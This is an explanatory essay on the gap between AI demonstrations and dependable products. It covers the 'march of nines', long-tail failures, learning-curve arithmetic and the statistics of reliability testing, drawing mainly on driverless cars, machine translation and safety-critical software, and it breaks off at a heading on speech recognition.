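# The gap between AI demonstrations and dependable products

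## What separates a demonstration from a dependable product?

Speech recognition, machine translation, robotics and automated driving all produced systems that performed impressively in public long before anyone could rely on them, in some cases decades before. A *demonstration* shows a system on cases that its makers chose or could prepare for, usually with few trials and with people ready to step in. *Deployment* is regular use on whatever cases arrive, by people who did not build the system and who suffer the consequences when it fails. A shop assistant who runs a robot vacuum cleaner across a bare display floor is giving a demonstration. Deployment begins when a customer uses it in a flat with phone cables, socks and a dog's water bowl on the floor.

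Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a driverless car with a friend who worked at what is now Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. The car made no mistakes, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The project had begun in 2009, when around a dozen Google engineers fitted a Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025). Waymo was slow to build a large service, but by March 2026 it was giving nearly 500,000 rides a week in 10 cities, according to the podcast Cheeky Pint.

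Karpathy calls the work done over such a decade a "march of nines". A system's *failure rate* is its number of failures per stated unit of use, such as a word, a mile or a task. A *nine* is a tenfold cut in that rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. An alarm clock used daily fails about three times a month with one nine, three or four times a year with two, and about once in three years with three. Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

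In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a similar rule in years. He writes that after a laboratory demonstration, a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement to work 99.9% of the time, and about ten more for each additional nine. Karpathy guessed that his five years at Tesla covered two or three nines, or roughly two years each, a fifth of Brooks's figure. Neither offers a measurement or names a unit, so both rules are impressions from long experience. If they are roughly right, progress will seem to stall even while the work continues as before, because going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and the next step adds less than one.

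Much of that work goes into the *long tail*, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of what a system encounters. Most calls to a hotel's front desk concern towels, checkout times and the wifi password. The rest concern hundreds of different problems that each come up only once, such as a bird in the room or a tooth down the sink. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* lists examples from roads, including blizzards, tumbleweeds, plastic bags and sheets of styrofoam. It contrasts them with chess, where no unknown piece can appear on the board and brute computing force eventually won. Human drivers deal with the styrofoam by using general knowledge unrelated to driving. Brooks argues that a system without such knowledge needs training for each of these events.

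### Four sources of the gap

A system that performs perfectly in a demonstration can still disappoint its buyers for four separate reasons, and fixing one may not help with the other three.

The person giving a demonstration chooses the cases. Brooks says that graduate students in a robotics laboratory who have worked hard on an idea will do everything they can to help the robot get through its demonstration. A video hides more than a live demonstration because viewers can't tell how many takes it took or how general the solution is, and some makers have sped up the footage or had a person steer the robot remotely. Karpathy similarly discounts demonstrations most heavily when they were prepared for an audience, and slightly less when a visitor can interact with the system. The remedy is to let somebody else pick the cases, ideally from the place where the system will work.

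Even if the cases are chosen fairly, ten runs are too few to reveal a rare failure, and only more trials can fix this. If a system succeeds 99% of the time and each run is independent, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. At 10,000 runs a day, the same system would fail about 100 times a day. A system ten times as reliable would fail about ten times a day and have a 99% chance of ten clean runs, but hardly anyone watching a demonstration could tell the two apart. Even a system that fails one time in ten would get through ten runs without a failure about a third of the time.

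More trials do not help, however, if someone other than the intended user supplies the inputs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models (programs that answer text with text) the full text of each of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, 60 times per model. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine facing the same scenarios at home, and randomly assigned them either to consult one of the models or to use whatever source they normally would. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without one.

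Both halves of the study used the same scenarios, and each model had 600 runs, so neither selective choice of cases nor a shortage of trials can explain the drop. It happened in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left things out. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Second, participants often failed to include the right suggestion in their final answer. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study remains more useful as evidence about testing methods. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the scores were higher and only weakly correlated with the results from people. Finding this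 kind of failure takes trials with the people who will use the system, and fixing it may mean changing how the system asks questions rather than its medical knowledge.

The last source of the gap is that each failure can do more harm in a product than in a demonstration, even if failures are no more frequent. A robot car that freezes on a test track embarrasses its makers and wastes a minute. Brooks reports that driverless cars in San Francisco wandered into the scenes of fires and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses, and firefighters could neither move them nor talk to a driver. A stall there can result in someone losing their house. Karpathy likewise finds the gap between demonstration and product widest where failures have serious consequences. Builders can make such stalls rare enough to tolerate, or make each one less harmful, for instance by giving emergency crews a way to move the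 car.

### The same 99% in different units

A success rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as one attempt. Dictation software that gets 99% of words right makes about five mistakes in a 500-word letter, which the writer can correct in a minute. A warehouse arm that attempts 600 picks an hour and succeeds at 99% of them fails six times an hour, so a worker has to attend to it about every ten minutes. The arm may or may not save enough to justify that worker's wages.

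A taxi service that was 99% reliable per mile would be disastrous. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026. At that volume, one failure per hundred miles would mean about 40,000 failures a week, or about four every minute. Patel suggested in the Karpathy interview that a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles. He gave no source and did not say what counts as a mistake, but if the figure is right, human drivers are between five and six nines reliable per mile.

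The number of nines for a single system can change with the unit. Waymo's weekly miles were spread over more than 400,000 rides, or roughly ten miles each. A car that succeeded on 99% of miles would complete only about 90% of ten-mile rides without a failure, so a company could truthfully advertise two nines per mile or one per ride.

Two machine translation systems with similar success rates turned out to be very different products. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) notes that a published review could leave readers thinking that Taum-Meteo and Metal both worked about 80% of the time. Taum-Meteo translated Canadian weather forecasts, around five million words a year, and its 80% was the share of the input it handled without passing the text to a professional translator. Metal attempted unrestricted text, and its figure, somewhere between 45% and 85%,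 was the share of its translations that evaluators judged correct. Taum-Meteo was close to completely solving a small problem, while Metal had partly solved a very large one. Taum-Meteo later reached 97%, and much of the gain came from better communication lines, because line noise had caused many of the failures.

### Three ways to ship early

Taum-Meteo went into daily service in 1977, decades before general machine translation was any good. Its makers avoided the long tail of language rather than solving it, and builders of other systems can do the same in three ways.

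One way to make a product dependable is to narrow its *operating domain*, the places, conditions and inputs it is meant to handle. A pizza shop that delivers only within two miles and never in snow has a narrow one. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the "operational design domain", a term that *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes from the industry standard SAE J3016. The limits can concern geography, weather, time of day or road features. *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from the standards organisation ASAM, gives the examples of a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes and a motorway system for dry conditions only. University of York guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, advises that developers may need to restrict the stated conditions further if they cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough within them. Translation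 researchers independently adopted the same remedy. *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* (Knight, 1997) describes colleagues building high-quality systems for weather reports and heavy-equipment manuals because word-for-word translation of general text was mostly terrible.

Limiting a self-driving vehicle to a narrow set of operating conditions removes many of the rare situations it would otherwise have to handle, but also reduces the number of customers it can serve. The limit also creates a new task, because the vehicle must reach a safe state when those conditions no longer hold, either by handing control to a human driver or by putting itself in a low-risk condition, such as stopping at the roadside.

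Builders can also keep a *human backstop*, a person who checks, corrects or takes over from the system, either on the spot, like the attendant at a row of self-checkout tills, or remotely. Often the user does this job unpaid. Brooks points out that a Roomba has a handle so that its owner can lift it out of trouble, and that people who use a search engine do the final filtering themselves. In other cases the company employs people whom customers don't see. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Waymo says that these agents never drive the cars but answer questions the cars send, and that the cars' software can reject the answers.

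For its 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies that develop automated vehicles how often remote helpers step in. All seven use such helpers, and all refused to disclose the number. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of a service's reliability comes from the software and how much from the staff. Remote helpers can also make mistakes. The report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote helper gave the car wrong information.

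Correcting a machine's output can also take longer than doing the work without it. Church and Hovy reviewed trials in which professional translators corrected a computer's rough draft. In one, a Canadian government trial, translating from scratch was almost twice as fast as correcting the machine's draft, counting every step. Even when the evaluator excluded the computer's running time, the time spent typing in texts and a round of dictionary updates, the machine route was 5% slower. None of the participants wanted to keep using the system.

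The remaining option is to choose uses where errors do little harm. A rough translation that would be useless in a contract may be good enough for a researcher deciding whether a foreign article deserves a proper translation, since a clumsy sentence will only puzzle her for a few seconds. Church and Hovy recommended that builders look for such uses first and design the evaluation afterwards. They anticipated the complaint that this amounts to rigging the test, and answered that an easy application is a realistic choice if people get real value from it. They warned against applications that seem valuable only because they look as though they should scale up to something useful, but don't.

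## Why do the last few percentage points cost so much?

Builders who can't narrow the operating domain, have a person ready to step in or find users who forgive errors have to eliminate the failures. They usually wait for a failure, find its cause and change the system to prevent it from recurring. This works well at first because the most common failures appear first. Later failures take longer to appear, and fixing each one makes less difference.

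### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults discovered in the company's software after customers began using it. He estimated that about a third of them would each cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years of running on a single machine. Such faults show up only because many customers run the same program. On 10,000 machines, a fault this rare appears about twice a year.

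*Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) notes that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures in use. Removing one fault that causes a failure every month prevents as many failures as removing 60,000 of the rarest faults, which each cause one every 5,000 years.

Adams studied whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. He concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a few frequent faults, which customers found early in a program's life. After the code had been used for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off ignoring most newly found faults until they caused a problem. Installing fixes takes work, and a fix can contain a mistake of its own.

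The number of faults a team has fixed is a poor guide to how reliable its product has become. Fenton and Neil describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that went on to have almost no faults in use. The testers may have tested those modules more thoroughly, but the study had no data on testing effort.

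### How much is still unseen?

Adams could study only faults that somebody had already found. A system in real use also fails on kinds of case that nobody has recorded yet. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate how common such cases are. They estimated the chance that the next case will be of an unseen kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen.

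Suppose a lost-property office has logged 2,000 items, mostly umbrellas, gloves and phones, and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, such as a tuba or a glass eye. The chance that the next item will be of a new kind is about 60 in 2,000, or 3%. This is because any of the logged items could just as easily have arrived last, and the last item would have been of a new kind only if it was one of those 60.

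A sorting machine that handled every familiar kind of item perfectly and failed on every new one would fail about 3% of the time, even if its makers had fixed every failure they had ever seen. This estimate assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. An estimate based on a log that the office kept only in summer would not account for winter items such as skis.

How fast the share of unseen cases falls depends on how the rare cases are distributed. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) worked this out for the simplest learner he could devise, which memorises the right answer for each kind of case it meets and fails on every other kind.

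Rank the kinds from commonest to rarest, and suppose that the frequency of the i-th kind is roughly 1/i^a, where a is a number greater than 1. With a = 2, the tenth kind accounts for about one case in 100 and the hundredth for about one in 10,000. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. If a kind has frequency p, the chance that none of the first n cases belonged to it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next case does belong to it, and is new, is p(1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives the learner's failure rate.
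2. The term (1 − p)^n is close to 0 when p is well above 1/n, and close to 1 when p is well below it. After n cases, the learner has therefore met nearly all the kinds more frequent than 1/n and few of the others. The boundary falls where 1/i^a equals 1/n, which is at rank n^(1/a).
3. All the kinds beyond rank i together make up a share of roughly 1/i^(a − 1). Putting the boundary rank in place of i gives an unseen share of roughly 1/n^(1 − 1/a).

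With a = 2, the unseen share falls as one over the square root of n. After 100 cases the learner knows about the ten commonest kinds and fails roughly 10% of the time. After 10,000 cases it knows about a hundred kinds and fails about 1% of the time. The third nine takes about a million cases. Each nine needs 100 times as much data as the one before, and the price is very sensitive to a:

| a | Share still unseen after n cases | Data needed for each further nine |
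|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1/n^(2/3) | about 32 times as much |
| 2 | about 1/n^(1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | about 1/n^(1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | about 1/n^(1/5) | 100,000 times as much |

A lower value of a puts more of the total into rare kinds. Hutter shows that even if frequencies fall much more steeply than in any row of the table, for instance by halving at each rank, the failure rate falls only as 1/n, so each additional nine still takes ten times as much data.

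The tail can also end. Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words appeared only once. A power law (a formula of the form 1/n^b) fitted the learning curve reasonably well over an intermediate range. But because the set of words was finite, the errors fell faster than the power law predicted once there was enough data. A system with a closed list of inputs, such as the valid postcodes of one country, can reach the end of its tail in the same way.

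Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the same formula from a general model of learning by experience. He reports that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work reached it independently of those studying neural networks. Both derivations overstate the learner's ability by assuming that it masters a kind of case after a single example, when real systems often need many. They also understate it by assuming that the learner can't apply what it knows about one kind of case to another.

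### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

In Karpathy's "march of nines", each nine takes the same amount of work, while under the formula with a = 2, each nine takes 100 times as much data as the last. Both can be true only if an hour of work accomplishes much more at the end of the project than at the beginning, or if the cases don't follow the distribution the formula is based on.

Each nine takes the same amount of work when there are a fixed number of kinds of case, all equally common. With 100 such kinds, the unseen share after n cases is 0.99^n, so about 230 more cases cut it tenfold, however low it already is. More generally, Novikov states that improvement is exponential when each trial removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. A machine that reads one printed digit at a time may come close to these conditions, but a car on public roads doesn't, because it meets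 red lights every few minutes and loose sheets of styrofoam perhaps once a year.

Engineers can also create rare cases instead of waiting for them. A car company, for example, can drop a mattress on a test track a hundred times in an afternoon. Novikov notes that a machine learning system's error can fall exponentially when the system selects its examples so that each one shrinks the uncertainty by a fixed factor. But engineers can only create the cases they think of, and the most harmful cases are often ones that nobody anticipated.

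Otherwise the amount a team gets done per hour must grow exponentially. With a = 2, each nine requires 100 times as many cases and about ten times as many kinds of case. On these assumptions, the two or three nines that Karpathy credited to his time at Tesla would have required 10,000 to a million times as many cases at the end as at the start, and the engineers would have dealt with 100 to 1,000 times as many kinds. No company can expand its staff that much, but it could still keep pace if customers' cars collected the data, software picked out the unusual moments and retraining replaced most fixes written by hand.

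The claim fails when that growth stops. A company with ten cars can get 100 times as much data by building a fleet of a thousand. Waymo already drives over four million miles a week, and would need to drive about 400 million a week to repeat that increase. The claim also fails where a person has to investigate each failure, as after an injury, because investigators don't get ten times faster with each added nine of reliability. Karpathy's remark is best read as describing how the work felt while data and computing power were growing quickly.

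### Fixing failures one at a time

Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a team can keep fixing every failure it sees and still make almost no progress. This happens when the failures come from a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of causes that are each extremely rare.

Imagine two cars that both fail once every 1,000 miles. The first has ten kinds of failure, and each occurs once in 10,000 miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Over 100,000 miles, each car fails about 100 times. The first car's engineers see each of their ten problems about ten times and fix them all, and their car no longer fails. The second car's engineers see about 100 different problems. If they fix every one perfectly, 99,900 remain, and the failure rate has fallen by 0.1 per cent.

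Before the repairs, the two cars have the same failure rate and would do equally well in a demonstration. The Good-Turing estimate differs between them because almost all of the second car's failures have a cause that appears only once, while almost none of the first car's do. A company that records the cause of each failure can therefore check whether its fixes are likely to prevent many later failures, provided that its engineers don't file failures with different causes under one label.

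Whether the second team is stuck depends on how much it can drive. Its engineers would need about 230 million miles to encounter 90% of the problems and gain one nine of reliability. That would take 230 years for a test programme covering a million miles a year, but only a little over a year for a fleet driving four million miles a week. The engineers would then have some 90,000 problems to fix.

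Engineers saw the same slowdown in other machinery. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, describes the cycle of testing, finding causes and redesigning. Rarer failures tend to appear later, so each round of testing has to run longer to find any. The paper reports that most data show a brief period of frequent failures followed by a long period at a constant low rate. Koopman's argument predicts that constant rate, but parts that break at random would also produce it, so it doesn't prove there is a heavy tail. Similarly, Novikov notes that three different mechanisms produce power laws in learning curves, and that these are practically impossible to tell apart in real data.

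Programmers can also try to prevent faults instead of finding them later. *Cleanroom software engineering* describes a process in which programmers check their code by mathematical reasoning before anyone runs it, in place of the usual debugging. A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, so programmers don't have to wait for rare failures to appear. But it requires an exact statement of what the program should do, which is available for a payroll calculation but not for driving past a school as children are leaving.

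### When one lesson covers many cases

The main objection to this arithmetic is that a good system doesn't learn its cases one by one. If a car's software has the general knowledge to judge that a tumbleweed is light and harmless, it can also judge plastic bags, empty boxes and thousands of other objects that its makers never listed.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from scratch, and that general models now supply both. For instance, a car should no longer need specific training to respond when someone at the roadside waves it around an obstacle. Karpathy was not sure how much general models provide without further work. He said that language models still have many gaps and are poor at going beyond the kind of material found on the internet.

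The objection is right in principle, but how much it helps depends on how many kinds of case each lesson covers. Suppose the system learns in groups of ten, so that one example teaches it ten kinds of case of similar rarity. With a = 2, it needs only about a tenth as much data to reach any given failure rate. But the groups still have a long tail with the same value of a, so the next nine still takes 100 times as much data as the last. To lower that multiple, each lesson has to cover more kinds of case as the cases get rarer. If each new lesson removed a fixed share of all the remaining failures, every nine would take the same number of lessons.

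Some kinds of data do allow a network to generalise far beyond its training examples. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with one in which a hierarchy of hidden rules generates the data, much as grammar generates sentences. A network that has learned the rules can handle combinations that were not in its training data. Its error stays high at first, then drops steeply around a certain number of examples, and experiments with image-recognition networks confirmed where the drop occurs. This is much better than memorising, but the network needs enough examples of each rule to infer it. If some of the rules are themselves very rare, further improvement again depends on waiting for rare examples.

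Measurements on large networks give this objection only limited support. Hutter cites work at Baidu and OpenAI which found that error falls as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents below 1/2 in OpenAI's case. At such exponents, cutting error tenfold takes more than 100 times as much data. These networks generalise, yet their error still follows a power law. However, the measurements cover average error across all test data, and failures on rare cases could fall faster or slower. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the pattern. He leaves open whether his formula holds for learners that generalise.

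### Fixes that cause failures

A change that removes one failure can introduce another. If a car brakes too hard for plastic bags, its engineers can make it less ready to brake for small pale objects, but it may then brake too late for a small white dog. In ordinary software, another part of the program may depend on the behaviour a programmer corrects. Neural networks are especially prone to this problem because training on new cases changes the numbers the network uses for every case.

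The danger grows as the remaining faults get rarer, because each fix prevents fewer failures. Suppose a fix removes one of Adams's 5,000-year faults but has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that strikes once a year. On average, the fix prevents 0.0002 failures a year and causes 0.01, or fifty times as many. The same fix would be well worth installing if the original fault struck every month.

Novikov's model shows how such losses can cap reliability. Suppose a learner has a 90% chance of mastering an unfamiliar kind of case each time it comes up, and a 1% chance of losing a kind it already knows each time that one comes up. Its success rate will level off at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or just under 99%, however long it practises. To reach 99.9%, its chance of loss would have to be about a thousandth of its chance of mastery. A training method that protects old skills can raise this cap, but extra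 data can't.

A fix can break cases that used to work, so engineers rerun old cases after every change. The number of reruns grows faster than the number of fixes, because each fix adds a case to rerun after every later one. A team that makes 100 fixes needs about 5,000 reruns, while 1,000 fixes need about 500,000. That may be practical in simulation. On a real robot arm, at ten minutes a run, 500,000 reruns would take more than nine years of continuous work, so the team has to rerun only a sample of the old cases and accept that some failures will come back unnoticed.

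## How much testing does it take to show that a system is reliable?

A team can fix every failure it finds and still not know how reliable its product is. Ten clean runs reveal little about rare failures. To find out, someone has to run the product long enough that a less reliable one would probably have failed.

### What a clean record shows

Assume that a system has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask how large p could be before such a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening:

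1. Set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Success rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 97% |
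| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 99.97% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 99.9997% |

Showing that a system succeeds 99% of the time takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 470 if one failure is allowed. A test of 100 tasks therefore can't establish that a language-model agent (a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools) is 99% reliable, even if the agent completes them all. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many trials.

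Drug companies use this rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. After a trial of 1,500 patients, a company can claim only that such a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 500. The true rate may be far lower, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run without a failure. The answer is that it has a 50% chance of running for as long again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Anyone who gives it a 50% chance of lasting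 a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed it was that reliable before the test began.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the study, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

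Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the company has to tell two similar rates apart. If its cars were 20% safer, a billion miles would bring about 9 deaths instead of 11, and luck alone could easily produce a difference of two. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 99 and 124. A count of 99 typically varies by about ten either way, so a gap of 25 is hard to put down to luck. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 11 billion miles would give the company an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, and that the hundred cars would need about 500 years. More common events need much less driving:

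| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The number of test miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate a 5% improvement in the death rate. By the same formula, demonstrating that a car halves the death rate would take roughly one billion miles.

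A bigger fleet covers the distance sooner. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. At the four million miles a week that Waymo was driving in early 2026, that distance takes about 16 months, while 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. The required distance can also grow, because a company that has to beat a falling death rate needs more miles each year. The American rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a limit of 0.71 and doubles the resulting mileage as a safety factor, which brings the failure-free distance to 844 million miles.

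### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers face a much stricter target. The critical systems of a civil airliner must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that makes this target seem less extreme. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

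*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few to measure the rate with any precision.

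One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have.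 Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one team's program mishandles a particular date, another team's is likely to as well. Measuring how often good versions fail together would take as much testing as this method was meant to avoid.

### What other evidence can add

Some products are very reliable. Bell's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people learned this from operating many of them. Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify confidence in that level of reliability before a product goes into use.

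A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a company has made ten products by the same method and all ten met their target, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next will meet it at 11 in 12. The company would need about 1,000 successes in a row to bring the chance of a miss below one in a thousand. Mathematical proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Changing a trusted design in small steps is safer than starting afresh, provided that the parts interact simply enough for engineers to predict what each change will do. Together, these kinds of evidence support a stronger claim than testing alone, but one still far short of the strictest targets.

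Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggested designing the surrounding system so that it relies less on any one program. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, plant designers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

Scheduled air travel is still remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) noted in a workshop talk on the same problem. The level of reliability that testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they complained that readers had wrongly attributed to them a fixed number of nines beyond which testing is useless.

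### Old miles and new software

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but companies keep changing their software and taking it to new places. A fix can make a program much worse, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain full confidence except another long run without failures. If a company's cars drive four million miles a week, and it updates the software every four weeks and treats each version as new, no version will be driven more than 16 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, the company could only show that the death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate.

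How far test results from an earlier version apply to a new one depends on what the update changed. They still apply if it changed only the colour of the dashboard, but they can't be fully relied on if it retrained the network that recognises pedestrians. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say that engineers often either keep all their old evidence or discard it. They propose a way to give it partial weight when driving conditions change.

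In their worked example, a car has driven in a city in winter and is about to drive there in summer. An assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Many sets of detailed beliefs would fit those figures, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. With that set, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

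The numbers are illustrative, and the method doesn't yet cover software updates. A company moving from a desert city to a snowy one would gain little from the method, because an assessor would have no reason to think the new city was as easy as the old one.

### Ways to manage with fewer miles

Simulation makes some very long tests practical. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that a program which receives one input a day meets even the one-in-a-billion target, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up in the same way. Engineers can also simulate rare events more often than they occur in reality. If children run into the road 1,000 times as often in the simulator as in the city, each resulting failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

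That correction works only if the engineers know how often children really run into the road and the simulated children behave like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made huge simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt is then about the test equipment, including whatever decides which runs count as failures. Teams that test cars on a library of difficult scenarios face a similar problem, because a car that passes all 5,000 scenarios may still be unsafe if none of them includes roadworks. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that such tests need better statistics.

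Another way to reduce the miles of testing needed is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. A test of a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could then show within a year that they crash no more often than human drivers.

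Crash rates are a guide to deaths only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human's. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car that almost never scraped a bumper but occasionally failed to detect a stopped lorry on a motorway could have a very low crash rate and still kill more people per mile than human drivers do. How deadly a crash is also depends on who is hit, because seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians.

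Near misses are even more common, but identifying one requires judging what would otherwise have happened. If a car's safety monitor slams on the brakes and the car hits nothing, the braking may have prevented a crash or been a false alarm. Engineers can simulate the same few seconds without the braking, but the result depends on how they expect other drivers to react. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use them cautiously.

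Companies can also release a system in stages, putting more people at risk only as the evidence grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme in which each stage is governed by a cautious forecast of failure-free driving over a limited period. A small first stage limits the harm, since even a car ten times as deadly as a human driver would kill about 0.1 people on average in its first million miles. But for the same reason, a million miles without a death reveals very little about the death rate. The public also takes part in the test whether it wants to or not. And an update sent to every car at once can undo the protection of a gradual release.

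A *safety case* is a structured argument that combines these kinds of evidence. It breaks a claim such as "this car is safe enough for this town" into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each and lists the assumptions, so a reviewer can look for the weakest point. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, gives reviewers a structure for examining that evidence.

The failure rate that a safety case supports can depend mostly on one assumption. A boiler's shut-off program might fail only once in a million demands as long as its pressure sensor works. If the sensor gives a wrong reading once in a thousand demands, and the reviewer assumes the program fails each time, the safety case supports a failure rate of only about one in a thousand. The reviewer also needs to know how far to trust each kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers weren't collecting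 the figures that would help, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

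## Why did speech recognition take decades to become dependable?

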